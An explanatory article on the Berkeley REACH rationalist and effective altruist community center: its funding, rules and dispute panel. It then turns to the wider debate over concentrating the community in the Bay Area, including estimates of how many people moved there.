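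The appeal brought pledges to more than $5,000 a month. One supporter raised a monthly donation to $600, and people thousands of miles away signed up to give $10 or $40. One-time donations, together with the other gifts that month, came to about $18,000, of which $11,000 went on a deposit. Spikes signed a lease from August 1, 2018, to August 31, 2019.

One reader observed that this was the third community institution in a few years to come within days of closing and then suddenly raise the money. Each donor had reason to wait, since a gift is worth more if the place would close without it, but this meant the organizers could only find out that they had enough support by nearly closing.

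Spikes, who posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as sdspikes, listed three grants from later in the year: $24,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in October, $5,000 from the EA Meta Fund in November for a panel to handle disputes, and $14,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism in December. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Centre for Effective Altruism had both turned her down that spring. The table compares the grants with a year of other income, assuming that pledges and room rentals stayed at their September level.

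| | Over one year |
|---|---|
| Monthly pledges ($4,478 a month) | $53,736 |
| Guest rooms (about $1,500 a month) | about $18,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $24,000 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $14,000 |
| EA Meta Fund, for the dispute panel | $5,000 |
| Total income | about $115,000 |
| Rent ($6,000 a month) | $72,000 |

Income from pledges and guest rooms almost exactly matched the rent before fees. After fees, which one donor estimated at nearly 8% of pledges, it probably fell about $4,000 short. The grants therefore had to pay for everything else, including someone to run the center.

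Spikes thought managing the center took 10 to 30 hours a week. If the whole $24,000 grant had gone to a manager working 20 hours a week for a year, the pay would have been about $23 an hour. At the same rate, a full-time manager would have cost $48,000. After rent, fees and the dispute panel, only about $33,000 was left, which also had to cover furniture and supplies, so the center could afford little more than a part-time manager. Spikes had already taken outside work two days a week that spring, and in August she started a mostly remote job of 20 hours a week while remaining executive director.

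She charged less for the rooms than she could have because she wanted visitors who knew nobody to be able to afford them. She also worried that running the rooms like a hotel would leave less attention for events. For the same reason, she did not want to charge people to work there. She preferred Patreon, where people could decide what the center was worth to them.

### Who should pay for a shared room

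The Centre for Effective Altruism said its first refusal was because Spikes's group was new and had no track record, and because she had not defined clearly enough what would count as success or failure. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative declined at least partly because REACH did not yet have charitable status.

In *Humans need places*, Hoffman objected to the first of these decisions. He argued that if funders want an account of a project's impact in advance, the founder of anything speculative must either sell a plan she knows she won't follow or stick to a bad plan to keep her word. Work whose benefits are hard to measure would then go unfunded, or somebody would do it unpaid.

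He also argued that anyone who had helped recruit people into the community was morally obliged to provide a corresponding share of support once they arrived, and that those who could not provide it should not recruit. He thought the center would be adequately funded only when it paid Spikes enough to do more of this kind of work.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer from the New York community, agreed in a comment on April 23. He concluded from the refusal that the Centre for Effective Altruism was no use for building real community or for investing in things that are hard to measure, "even when they're obviously great".

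Another commenter on Hoffman's post thought the project might not be worth the money. The commenter said that funders had backed other speculative work, including the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative itself, without demanding proof. The Bay Area already had plenty of group houses, conferences and parties, the commenter argued, so a new center should go somewhere that lacked them. The commenter also guessed that the center had been refused funding because it was mainly for rationalists. Spikes corrected this, explaining that it had begun as a project for effective altruists only and that she opened it to rationalists after the refusal because the two groups overlapped so much in Berkeley.

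The refusal looks reasonable for a project that was a few weeks old, and Arnold, who badly wanted the center to succeed, said he roughly agreed with it. About eight months later, the Centre for Effective Altruism gave the project a grant. Spikes had by then collected a sign-in sheet and some testimonials, which were hardly proof of impact, so the funder was evidently willing to pay for something hard to measure once it existed. Mowshowitz's judgment was too harsh on this point, though he made it eight months before the grant. Hoffman's complaint holds up better, because funders who wait for a track record leave the founder to pay for acquiring one, and most organizers do not have $10,000 to spare.

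His moral argument is a less precise guide to who should pay and how much. It applies most directly to the people and organizations that had urged others to come to Berkeley, and less clearly to a funder with local groups all over the world. It also doesn't imply a specific amount, since a recruiter could meet the obligation by paying for a therapist or a mediator instead of a room.

### Arnold's case, and the cheaper alternatives

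Arnold admitted he was biased, because he expected to use the center a lot. He had several friends in the Bay Area when he moved there, but wrote that Berkeley had not felt like home until he went to one of the center's weekly meetups.

Arnold thought Berkeley's public events were weak because its private ones were so strong. In New York, anyone with the energy to organize things put it into the public meetup. In Berkeley, the same person could volunteer for half a dozen organizations that claimed to be saving the world, and after running a few meetups had usually made enough friends to no longer need meetups. A center, he thought, would make events easy enough to hold that people with a little spare energy would hold them. Small events would also let newcomers practice taking responsibility. He had started with a winter solstice party for 20 people, and two years later was running one for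 a couple of hundred.

His main argument for paying was that people should buy things they enjoy. Someone who would pay $15 for a movie should be willing to pay at least $10 for a good meetup. If 20 people came each week and 15 of them could afford it, the meetup would be worth at least $600 a month, and three to six such events a week would be worth $1,800 to $3,600. The rent, less what guests paid for their rooms, was $4,500 a month. For events alone to cover that, each of those 15 people would have had to value an evening at $12.50 to $25, before anyone paid a manager. That is not an absurd price for an evening out, and people also used the center to work and to meet friends, but a lot of people would have had to find it worth about that much every week.

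Arnold was more cautious about asking charitable funders. He thought the center belonged on an effective altruist's giving list, but not at the top, and he suggested that grantmakers match what local people gave. As evidence that meetups could matter, he cited the Boston group, whose volunteers helped launch the Future of Life Institute, and the New York group, which he thought had helped connect Holden Karnofsky with a researcher who influenced GiveWell. He credited these results to ordinary meetups, so they support holding meetups more than renting a building.

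Arnold pledged $100 a month, then reduced it to $50 so that he would have money left for other community projects, although he thought the center was worth $100 to him. He warned people who got nothing out of meetups not to give from a vague sense of duty.

In the comments on *Last chance to fund the Berkeley REACH*, the most persistent critic was a visitor from the Prague community who agreed that people need spaces but wanted a comparison with cheaper ones. The critic estimated that paying somebody to stand at CFAR's door for an hour a week would cost about $750 a year, and that covering four meetups a week would cost $3,000, or half of one month's rent at REACH. The critic also suggested that visitors could find a couch through a web page and that group houses could be paid to take them, and pointed to venues in Moscow and Prague that ran as a café and a tea house.

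One reply was that hiring a doorkeeper would miss the point, because people needed to be able to turn up at nearly any hour without feeling they were imposing on someone. Staffing CFAR's door all day, every day, would cost about $40,000 a year. CFAR also did not seem to want the job, and sometimes needed its office for its own work.

This is a good answer if most of the value came from casual visits, but a weaker one if it came from scheduled events. One regular host said that without the center their meetup would have moved to a room at the university or a public library. Those places had disadvantages, but the meetup would probably have survived.

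The critic also asked why a community of hundreds would have trouble paying for a room if it really wanted one, and saw no obvious reason for grantmakers to make up the difference if only a small part of the community did. A supporter who already gave monthly answered that well-paid programmers who stretched their finances to fund the center would be less free to back other new projects or take a lower-paid job at a charity. The supporter thought 50% to 70% of the money should come from local donors and the rest from effective altruist grants. Based on the figures in the table, pledges made up about 56% of the combined total of pledges and grants, which is within that range, although not all of the patrons were local.

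The critic also worried about appearances. Strangers who had read about the center on Alexander's blog were turning up, and the critic feared they would find a cramped room with a used-clothing exchange and conclude that these people were not serious about changing the world. On a later visit, the critic noticed that the back rooms looked more like a place to work than a thrift store and that Spikes seemed less stressed, and thought the center was moving in a good direction.

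### Rules, complaints and the dispute panel

The center served people who did not know each other, so it had to make its rules clearer than a group house, which can manage without written rules because the residents decide whom to let in. In a July survey with about 40 responses, supporters said they were unsure when they could drop in or whether they had to keep quiet while others worked, and found the social norms confusing. Spikes scheduled quiet working days, appointed "stewards" who could open the building and host events, and wrote a code of conduct, according to the *Berkeley REACH Supporters Update*.

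She also set up a panel to approve the stewards and settle disputes, both at the center and in the surrounding community. Supporters could vote for the panel's members in late September if they had given at least $50, volunteered for five hours or run three events.

The panel came too late to prevent the center's most public dispute. In *Why I am no longer supporting REACH* (November 2018), Hoffman withdrew the support he had announced that spring. In June the center had excluded a close friend of his while it considered an investigation, and neither Hoffman nor the friend had learned the details of the accusation. Hoffman asked about progress in September and had received no answer a month later. He wrote that people may run their own living rooms this way, but a community space needs standards its members can understand. Without them, he wrote, he could not protect himself or tell whether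 his friend was a danger to anyone.

Spikes replied that the main accusation was public and that she had also received confidential reports, which she would not share without the consent of the people who made them. Together they seemed to her to warrant an investigation, but she had neither the experience nor the means to run one. She had therefore asked for nominations to a panel, then asked again because some people thought too few had seen the first call. Once elected, the panel had to deal with a more urgent case first, and she had also been going through several personal crises. She regretted the delay, but said that she had only asked the friend to stay away until there was a proper process, and had never used the word "ban". A later commenter thought that the request had the same effect as a ban for the person excluded.

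Both had a point. If Spikes had disclosed the reports, people might have stopped making them, and if she had ignored them, she might have put other visitors at risk. But a five-month exclusion without stated charges is hard to defend as temporary. The underlying problem was that a part-time manager had taken on a job that Berkeley's private houses could avoid by not inviting someone. Hoffman still thought the center was underfunded, and wondered whether it would have served people like him better with more money.

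### What newcomers got from it

A donor asked Spikes to name results that would show, within a year, whether the center was doing good beyond giving its members a pleasant place to go. Spikes, who posted on LessWrong as stardust, declined to make predictions. But she estimated that at least five people had become much more involved in the community than they would have been otherwise, and said that some of them were applying for jobs in areas that effective altruists considered important. At least one person had found a short contract through the center. Berkeley had no effective altruism meetups before she started hers, which by then drew 8 to 25 people.

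The best evidence that the center helped newcomers is their own accounts. One person who had been in Berkeley for a week had already worked there, attended several events and, during a difficult time, got Spikes's help finding somebody to talk to. A lonely member who already lived in the area walked in, joined a conversation and left with company for dinner. A respondent to the July survey had worried before arriving about finding people to socialize with outside work, and now just went to the center. These accounts are not a fair sample, because they answered an organizer's request for stories, and people who came once and did not enjoy it had little reason to write.

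The newcomer who had been there for a week also mentioned an old complaint that public meetups mostly introduce new people and travelers to each other, not to established members. This was partly true of the center too, though a few established people did come. It may not have been much of a failing because, as Spikes noted, established members often had no room for more friends, while other newcomers usually did. She used events to get to know strangers and decide whether she trusted them enough to invite them to private gatherings. Strangers could therefore get in without already knowing somebody, although she still had to choose them. The critic from Prague saw a risk that some visitors would settle for the easiest place to enter and never reach the private ones, where they would have gained more.

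None of this shows that the center caused anyone to move to Berkeley. The closest evidence is another survey response, from someone who was glad to know that there was a "default couch" if they needed one, but who had apparently already decided to move to the Bay Area. One distant donor pledged $40 a month partly as a bet that the center might help them connect with people if they ever ended up in the Bay Area. The center may have made some people more willing to come or stay, but Spikes did not ask visitors about either.

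The center also opened too late to explain the earlier moves to the Bay Area. The CFAR alumni who had reported moving there by June 2017 arrived well before it opened. The core of Melbourne's rationalist community had left for the Bay Area too, according to *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, a reply to Mowshowitz and Hoffman. Other people's hiring, workshops and invitations had already brought together the community that Spikes was trying to look after.

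### After the first lease

With steadier funding, Spikes planned to do more outreach. For May 2019, she and two volunteer facilitators, who worked at Stuart Russell's center and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, organized a free weekend workshop on effective altruism for up to ten people. Participants paid for their own travel, so it was mainly useful to people who already lived nearby.

The center was still open when its lease ran out at the end of August 2019. *Effective Altruist Group Debugging at REACH* (hamnox, 2019) announced an evening there on September 4 for effective altruists to help each other with problems in their lives. *Rationality Meetup at REACH (Gratitudes)* (hamnox, 2019) announced a meetup the next evening about gratitude and whether practicing it does any good.

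It is not clear when or why the center closed after that. The pandemic stopped public gatherings in Berkeley six months later, which would have left the center with a high rent and few visitors, but it may have closed earlier or for another reason. Berkeley's rationalists now have a much larger venue, Lighthaven. *Berkeley Meetup This Wednesday*, a post on Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, invited readers there in June 2026.

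## The argument for one large hub, and the replies

By the time REACH opened, rationalists had been arguing for at least a year about whether so many of them should live in one place. LessWrong's page on the region cites, as an example of the debate, a May 2017 post by the blogger Ozy Brennan called "Why Do All The Rationalists Live In The Bay Area?" The title exaggerates, but the concentration was already obvious enough that people wanted an explanation.

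Few people wrote out a full case for moving. Scott Alexander's *To The Great City!*, from that July, announced his own move and didn't tell anyone else to follow. It comes closest to an argument in a letter he had written to himself in 2013, when he left the Bay Area for Michigan. He told his future self that if he ever wanted to stay in Michigan, he should stop and think, and remember his friends out west and the exciting intellectual climate, which he compared to Athens in 400 BC or Florence in 1400.

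The plainest recommendation to move to the Bay Area came from mingyuan, in a February 2018 post about what meetups are for. She had started a group in Chicago, realized she had no clear idea of its purpose, and interviewed members and organizers of eight groups around the world. She thought one useful thing a meetup could do was send people to the Bay Area. She knew this was controversial, but she thought moving there was one of the best things a person could do about existential risk, because it let people work at "aligned organizations" and find collaborators among hundreds of like-minded people. LessWrong's page on the region preserves this wording, but the post now recommends moving to "a major hub", which could also mean Oxford.

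These texts and the comments on them contain several separate claims: that people who live close together meet by chance and start projects, that they keep each other motivated, that the money is in the Bay Area, and that a young movement has to gather before it can spread. A reader can accept any one of these and reject the others.

### More people to meet

A larger group contains many more possible partnerships. Suppose 400 people can live either in one hub or in four separate groups of 100. The hub has 400 × 399 ÷ 2 = 79,800 possible pairs. Each group of 100 has 4,950, so the four groups have 19,800 in total. Bringing everyone together roughly quadruples the number of pairs who might run into each other.

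But nobody can keep up with 399 people. If each of the 400 has time for 30 acquaintances, Raymond Arnold's upper estimate, they will have 6,000 acquaintanceships whether they live together or apart. If each has six close friends, they will have 1,200 close friendships either way.

The hub gives people more choice, and the value of that depends on how rare a good match is. Someone who gets along well with one person in ten can expect to find about 10 such people in a group of 100 and about 40 in a hub of 400, and either is more than they have time for. But if only one person in 200 would make a suitable partner for some unusual project, the chance of finding at least one is about 39% in the group and 86% in the hub. The argument from numbers is therefore fairly good for rare collaborations and for people who find it hard to make friends elsewhere, but weak for everyone else.

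A commenter on Evan Gaensbauer's *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018) also suspected that the benefits of a growing hub might rise steeply for a while and then level off, since a newcomer would get little time with the people they most wanted to meet. Given the cost of moving, the commenter thought a typical rationalist might do better to stay put and build up another hub. They made an exception for AI researchers, who were rare.

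The new version of LessWrong began partly because Oliver Habryka knew Vaniver socially, which is the kind of rare match that the example favors. In 2018, mingyuan had named finding collaborators as a reason to move, but in 2020 LessWrong was still the only such project she felt confident citing.

People placed a high value on living near each other. In *PSA* (2023), a LessWrong post, maia told newcomers that the community was in Berkeley and Oakland, not spread across the Bay Area, and that many people put up with awful commutes to live near it. Their willingness to commute is better evidence than praise that residents wanted the company, but it doesn't show that living close together led to more projects.

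People who lived nearby might also hear ideas before anyone had written them down. A commenter quoted on LessWrong's page said that in-person discussions, for example at CFAR workshops, had "far outstripped" what was available in blog posts, and was happy that more of this material was starting to appear online. Publishing ideas online costs much less than moving, and it helps readers everywhere.

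### Staying motivated

In the summer of 2017, while driving across the country to Berkeley, Arnold explained in a comment why he was going. On every visit he had noticed a "palpable buzz in the air", a feeling that of course saving the world was something a person might do. He said this feeling had changed his life, and he thought it mattered a lot.

Alexander's letter reflects a related fear, that he would gradually lose his values among people who didn't share them. He never needed to open it, because after four years in Michigan he still remembered everything in it and his values had not drifted. He did not have to live among rationalists to remain one, but thousands of them read his blog, and most people who leave don't have that kind of contact with the community.

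Other reports conflict. One LessWrong commenter said they had improved most while running a local group that gave frequent public classes, and had not improved by moving to Berkeley and immersing themselves in the community. Another replied that their experience of living around Berkeley had been very different. Both rightly called their stories single data points.

### Whether Berkeley's culture helped the work

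In August 2017 Constantin, who lived in the community and liked it, questioned whether this enthusiasm produced much. She described Berkeley's rationalists as a haven for outcasts, a community whose real core value was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos", and she was glad it existed. Its members had set up shared houses and planned a center where children could learn without formal schooling, and she lived on the same street as her friends. But she thought that, as a community, they were not doing well at projects meant to change anything outside it.

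She argued that these projects need standards. A company or a university can't work unless it is able to turn people away, whereas a home has to take them in. Some rationalists had founded successful startups, but almost none of these employed only community members. She thought this was right, because a company should hire the most competent people, who are not necessarily the founder's friends. She worked on drug development at a company unconnected to the community. AI research likewise needed the strongest computer scientists, whoever their friends were. She advised people with ambitious goals to look for small, focused teams rather than expect their neighbors to form one.

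Constantin also doubted that living together made anyone more rational. She first recalled that members did no better than other educated people on a standard test of bias, but corrected herself after remembering a 2012 survey in which LessWrong readers did significantly better on such questions than the participants in the original studies. The survey was online, so the result doesn't show that Berkeley contributed to it.

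Her essay also partly replies to Alexander's comparison. She wrote that classical Athens had a remarkable record, but most of its roughly 300,000 people did not go down in history, so anyone building a new Athens should expect a lot of farming and weaving along with the philosophy. A commenter on *To The Great City!* used the same population figure to argue nearly the opposite, that a great culture does not need a city as big as New York. Both are right about Athens, but it was about a thousand times larger than the rationalist community in Berkeley.

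Zvi Mowshowitz, writing from New York, accepted Constantin's description and was horrified by it. He cited an essay by the investor Paul Graham, who thought that every great city sends its residents a message about what to want, and that Berkeley's was to live better. "The rationalists took on Berkeley, and Berkeley won," Mowshowitz wrote. He thought talented people had left their local groups to save the world and ended up in a culture devoted to having a good time.

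He did not object to people having a good time, because he thought most people won't give up friends and a home for a mission, and unhappy people burn out. But he wanted newcomers to be learning the community's founding texts and methods, and he wanted the highest honor to go to those who worked on the mission. New projects could then adopt the community's habits of honesty as their company culture. Without such a culture, he expected them to give in to the usual advice to worry less about accuracy. He therefore rejected Constantin's separation of the community from the work, although he agreed that plenty of good work could happen elsewhere.

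Constantin made the stronger argument about standards. A neighborhood can't dismiss people for poor results, and it would be an unpleasant place if it tried. Mowshowitz was asking for something milder, a shared expectation about what deserves respect, which a neighborhood can probably manage. Neither offered much evidence about whether Berkeley still had such an expectation, and Mowshowitz acknowledged that he was relying on Constantin's account because he did not live there.

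If Constantin was right, the usual argument for moving to Berkeley needs changing. People should move there if they would like living there, and someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should look for a good team, in Berkeley or elsewhere.

Ben Hoffman was gloomier than either, commenting that the rationalist project might have been real only very briefly, if at all, and now largely helped people find mates. Gaensbauer thought this went too far, since rationalists had built CFAR in 2012 or 2013, some years after LessWrong began. bendini's *The Craft & The Community*, which appeared that November, warned against explaining the problems by any single cause and grouped them under demographics, environment and culture. A commenter thought it fair to say that the Bay Area's culture would predictably divert attention and resources from the project, but wanted, before anyone proposed solutions,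 to understand why moving there had seemed like a good idea.

### Being near the money

One reader of Gaensbauer's post wrote that anyone who thought technology money was important had to be in the Bay Area and should "just accept that." The reader said there was money elsewhere, but it was less concentrated and its owners were less open.

Someone replied that this was the problem, because Bay Area donors treated people who lived elsewhere as not serious and so coerced them into moving. Other cities had plenty of money too, they argued, and the community would get more of it by spreading out than by gathering where there was the most. The first reader did not see how declining to give somebody money could count as coercion. They thought donors preferred people nearby because working with people far away was a bit more trouble.

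The first reader seems right about the donors' motives. Access to donors had also drawn the Singularity Institute and GiveWell to the region. But Open Philanthropy renewed its support for 80,000 Hours as it prepared to move to London, so a group that a funder already trusted could leave and keep its funding.

Arnold later gave the fullest version of the argument in a 2019 essay on what he called the Village and the Mission. He wrote that large organizations have to be near Silicon Valley's billionaires, partly for the money and partly to maintain a high level of trust. Small organizations have to be near the large ones, and so do people who hope to work for either or to start something new. The argument gets weaker at each step, because a fundraiser may need to have dinner with a donor, but a programmer who might one day apply to a small charity can fly in for the interview.

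### Gathering before growing

Another commenter on *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* compared the rationalists to a young religion. The commenter argued that new religions without a state behind them usually go through a period of being small and concentrated in one place before they can grow without breaking apart. The examples were the Jews in the desert, the Puritans in North America and the Mormons in Utah. A rationalist outside Berkeley in 2018 probably felt much like a Mormon outside Utah a century earlier. On this view, the concentration was a stage before growth, and nobody had to plan it.

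The commenter also mentioned the early Christians, who were scattered across the Roman Empire, and suggested that they had produced a different sort of community. This exception is too large to dismiss, since Christianity grew more than any of the other groups. The list also includes only groups that survived. A commenter on Arnold's 2019 essay made a similar point about villages, arguing that most settlements in history were temporary, like mining towns and garrisons, and that people who admire old villages are looking at the few that managed to stay together.

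Even if the comparison holds, it doesn't show how long the gathering should take. The commenter conceded that people worried about existential risk might think there was no time to wait. Gaensbauer agreed, and wanted rationalists to become a worldwide community much faster than religions do. He also doubted that the concentration could last, because even a movement that gathers in one city has to keep recruiting in others.

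### Losing organizers faster than groups could replace them

Gaensbauer, an organizer in Vancouver, argued that Berkeley was using up the groups it depended on. Its growth strategy, he wrote, had become by default to recruit the best people from local groups, and they were leaving faster than the groups could develop replacements. If enough groups collapsed at the same time, Berkeley would run short of recruits to replace the members every community loses, and it would start to shrink too. He thought this should trouble even people who saw local groups only as a source of talent for Berkeley.

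A second invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose there are 20 local groups, each with four capable organizers. A group that starts the year with at least two organizers trains one more that year, but a lone organizer is too busy to prepare a successor. The threshold of two roughly matches mingyuan's interviews, in which almost all the successful groups had at least two people in such roles.

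If one organizer from each group moves to Berkeley every year, each group keeps four organizers and Berkeley gains 20 people a year indefinitely. If two move, each group falls to three organizers after the first year, two after the second, one after the third, and none after the fourth.

| End of year | Organizers left in each group if two leave a year | Total arrivals in Berkeley if two leave | Total arrivals if one leaves |
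|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 1 | 120 | 60 |
| 4 | 0 | 140 | 80 |
| 7 | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| 10 | 0 | 140 | 200 |

Suppose also that 20 people leave Berkeley every year. At the slower rate of recruitment, its population stays the same. At the faster rate, it grows by 60 over the first three years and holds steady in the fourth. It then shrinks by 20 a year and falls below its starting size after the seventh year.

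For the first six years, though, the faster rate brings more people to Berkeley. Someone who expected dangerous AI within that time might reasonably prefer it. One critic of the concentration conceded that people who thought advanced AI was near and very risky might want to "burn whatever is available". Another participant asked whether work on existential risk was really an emergency that required neglecting everything else. There was no shortage of cash, and nobody knew how much time was left or what would turn out to help.

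The example depends on rates that nobody had measured. Gaensbauer wrote that, as far as he knew, virtually nobody was monitoring the situation. He had stories from a handful of cities, and the founder of Seattle's reading group disputed part of what he said about Seattle. The example also assumes that a group never restarts after its last organizer leaves, and that Berkeley has no other source of recruits. Several groups recovered, and people could find the community through blogs.

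In the comments, Gaensbauer was less worried than in the post. He thought a worldwide collapse quite unlikely for the foreseeable future, largely because immigrating to the United States was hard. Cheaper universities also kept many people in their home countries until their mid to late twenties, by which time some had settled down, so groups abroad were more stable than American ones.

### Medium-sized hubs

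Another reply, from a commenter, was that the movement should support its mid-sized hubs. The commenter thought the sizes of a healthy movement's hubs should roughly follow a power law. In the simplest version, the second-largest hub is half the size of the largest and the third is a third of the size, so if the largest has 400 people, the next three have 200, 133 and 100. Instead, the commenter saw one or two very big hubs, nothing in the middle, and many groups about a hundredth of the size that were struggling to exist.

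One respondent answered that a power law would look roughly like one or two big hubs followed by many very small groups. The available survey data, which were better for effective altruists than for rationalists, showed a more even distribution. Oxford, London, Seattle, Berlin and other cities had hubs similar in size to the Bay Area's, or at least medium-sized. If a power law were the goal, there would be a case for more concentration. But the respondent saw no reason to make it the goal, since power laws can arise from many causes, some harmless and some good. For example, if each additional researcher makes a place more useful to other researchers, it should attract more of them.

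The first commenter plotted the survey figures and agreed that there were enough medium-sized hubs. But the surveys counted everyone equally, including people who had done little more than fill in a form. If they had weighted people by how much work they did, the Bay Area would probably have looked much larger. A medium-sized group can get much less done after its most active members leave, even if most of its members stay.

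This last point is good and doesn't depend on the power law. The law is too flexible to guide anyone, because a steeper version gives hubs of 400, 100, 44 and 25, which would leave the middle nearly empty. The first commenter later made the more practical suggestion of looking at how young research fields and successful social movements had actually spread out.

The two also disagreed about individual cases. The respondent thought that an AI safety researcher in Japan could probably do more good by joining an existing group, most likely in the Bay Area, than by trying to start one at home. The first commenter suspected that such estimates were biased by people's existing desire to work in the most prestigious places.

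Another suggestion was that each city should offer something Berkeley lacked, much as university departments become known for different specialties. People in New York could start by finding out what others disliked most about the Bay Area. A New Yorker replied that this was a good idea if the attraction was strong enough, but that a failed attempt could be a disaster. MetaMed, a medical research startup, had partly been such an attempt, and the New York community lost several important members when it failed.

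### The charge of pressure

Some people objected mainly to how the hub's members recruited. One commenter on Mowshowitz's 2017 post about Berkeley's culture wrote that "the recruitment to Berkeley was very aggressive." To the commenter, it had sometimes felt as though anyone who didn't want to move as soon as possible was not really rational and was a waste of time to talk to. The commenter understood why people wanted more rationalists around them but thought moving everyone into one city was overkill.

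Gaensbauer quoted this comment in 2018 and said people in Vancouver had felt the same way. His follow-up, *Changes in Community Dynamics* (2022), appears to credit the words to Mowshowitz. The earlier account is more likely correct, since Gaensbauer wrote it closer to the time and presented the quotation as an example of what other people had said in the comments.

Mowshowitz had a similar complaint. He told Gaensbauer that he didn't know how to stop people from recruiting him, or his wife, "every chance they get". He had written many articles against it, but they had not helped, and the latest recruiting attempt had been the day before. He would have worked on building a community in New York, but he didn't because he didn't know how to keep Berkeley from raiding it. The expectation of losing people could stop others from starting anything, even in cities that lost nobody in a given year.

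Several people thought this language was unfair. One commenter said it was unhelpful to call it raiding, because "the people who migrate have agency." A member of the New York group said that his wife and several of his best friends had moved to New York from the Bay Area, and asked whether people in the Bay Area should complain that New York was draining them. He thought that most people would move several times over a few decades anyway, and that a better meetup next Tuesday was worth the effort even if some attendees later left.

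Gaensbauer believed that almost no one in Berkeley had meant to put pressure on other groups. He thought much of the pressure came from how Berkeley looked from a distance. People from elsewhere mostly visited for workshops, reunions and conferences, and went home with stories of a city where something exciting was always happening. They heard that the goal was to get hired by an organization working on existential risk, and they believed that only Bay Area projects got funding. People could feel left behind even if no one had tried to recruit them.

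The reply about free choice answers the charge of raiding, but it doesn't show that the result was good for everyone. An active member in New York, who hosted the meetup at home, thought a typical rationalist with most of their friends in the community would be personally better off in Berkeley. But they had no idea whether this was good for the community in the long run, and they found it very hard to keep losing friends. Each person who moves makes Berkeley a little more attractive and the group they leave a little less so. Because people deciding whether to move have no particular reason to consider the effect on the group they leave, free and sensible choices can still leave everyone with fewer good places to live.

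Someone who had lived in Berkeley for a few years disputed even the personal benefit. They had found it unpleasant and extremely expensive, had never felt they belonged, and had no trouble telling people to stay away.

Mowshowitz's complaint about being asked repeatedly is harder to dismiss, because he had publicly said no many times. But he was a prominent writer whom many people wanted nearby. His experience and one comment don't show how often ordinary members of local groups were treated the same way.

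### Second thoughts, 2019 to 2022

In a 2019 essay, Arnold tried to settle the dispute between Constantin and Mowshowitz by giving each part of what they wanted. The Mission was the outward-facing work. It had to be able to tell people that they were not yet good enough, and it could not promise to make them feel safe. The Village was the few hundred people who had come to live around the Mission, and its job was to look after its members. Arnold thought the Village should exist for its own sake and not as a quiet way of recruiting for the Mission. But he also thought the Village would fall apart without the Mission, which had attracted people and gave them something in common. He had seen several groups of atheists try to build a community with nothing to unite them, and fail.

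One commenter warned that people whose income and home both depend on the same cause may take criticism of it as a threat to their livelihood or family, and become unable to consider the criticism fairly. Arnold called this the strongest argument he could see for having a village without a mission at its center. He was not persuaded, because he expected people to become too attached to whatever a community is built around. The risk is still a drawback of having work, friends and housing in one small area, and moving more people there would not reduce it.

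Arnold didn't think the 300 or so people in Berkeley could move somewhere cheaper together, but his advice to outsiders was much more cautious than mingyuan's had been the year before. When asked whether people should move to Berkeley, he answered "maybe", and probably not for the sake of the Village, which still struggled to look after the people it had. He thought moving made most sense for people who already knew whom they would live with, had a job lined up in the Mission, or were ready to put in a lot of work. Others could visit for a few months first, he said. He also asked anyone who did move to try to find a replacement before leaving. If people did this, it would address most of Gaensbauer's worry.

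By 2022 Gaensbauer had changed his mind about much of what he had written. In *Changes in Community Dynamics* he wrote that rationalists were no longer the main group moving to the Bay Area. Effective altruism was much larger and growing faster, and its members were coming from all over the world. He also thought the resentment had faded, partly because the two movements had drawn together as the danger from AI came to seem more urgent. Companies in the Bay Area were developing most of the advanced AI, and he increasingly agreed that spreading the community out would take too much effort away from making that AI safe. Other things being equal, he would still have preferred a less concentrated community. He was less sure of all this than many others were, and since he had not organized a group for some years, he knew about the mood elsewhere only secondhand.

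Gaensbauer's main fear was still that local groups might lose organizers faster than they could replace them, and that if too many did so at once, the whole supply of talent could collapse. The incentive for organizers to move on was now explicit in effective altruism, where the Centre for Effective Altruism advertised its grants for local organizers partly by telling them that many earlier recipients had gone on to jobs at other organizations in the movement. The Centre had also begun helping city and national groups survive changes of leadership, but Gaensbauer thought it was too early to say whether that would work.

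The first person to reply to Gaensbauer had once urged people who could stay motivated over the internet to stay out of the Bay Area, so that other cities would have some ambitious people too, but was now losing interest in the idea. This person lived in Philadelphia, where the few people with interesting projects did not seem to do much for everyone else, and where people at meetups kept saying that free will was an illusion and trying to fix anything was pointless. They were thinking of trying another city, but a friend who used to live in the Bay Area had told them that people there were always working on projects, many of them "kinda dumb".

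## How many people moved, and who they were

Just before the pandemic, the Bay Area probably had between 400 and 600 rationalists. Nobody recorded how many of them had arrived between 2016 and 2018. About a hundred seems plausible, but that estimate is based on assumed rates.

### Counting houses

The best estimate of the community's size is in mingyuan's *Location Discussion Takeaways*. She counted about 30 rationalist group houses in Berkeley and about 8 in San Francisco. She assumed that five people lived in each and that about half of the community lived in group houses, which gives 190 people in the houses and 380 altogether. She had other reasons to think this was low, so she put the total at 400 or more.

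The answer depends heavily on the assumed number of residents per house and the assumed share of people living in group houses. The houses that Scott Alexander advertised around Ward Street in 2017 averaged about four and a half bedrooms, so four to six residents per house seems a sensible range. The share of people living in group houses affects the answer more and is harder to check.

| Share of the community living in group houses | 4 residents per house | 5 residents per house | 6 residents per house |
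|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 228 | 285 | 342 |
| Half | 304 | 380 | 456 |
| One-third | 456 | 570 | 684 |

In the 2016 LessWrong survey, 26.5% of those who answered the question lived with roommates. The share in Berkeley was presumably much higher, since rents were high and many people had come to live near friends. But one-third is not absurd, and mingyuan listed no houses in Oakland or the South Bay, which also suggests that 380 is too low.

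She checked the estimate against the winter solstice of 2019, which sold nearly 300 tickets, some of them to visitors and guests. If 250 went to local members and the community had 380 people, then two-thirds of the community came, which is a lot even for the main event of the year. If half came, the community had 500 people. Open meetups and parties usually drew about 150, and mingyuan was sure that they weren't the same 150 people every time.

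Ticket sales for the winter solstice are no help in measuring growth, because they partly reflect the size of the venue. The 2017 solstice sold out because the venue had lowered its attendance limit, apparently after a new reading of the fire code, according to a comment on *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*. The organizers then looked for a bigger venue.

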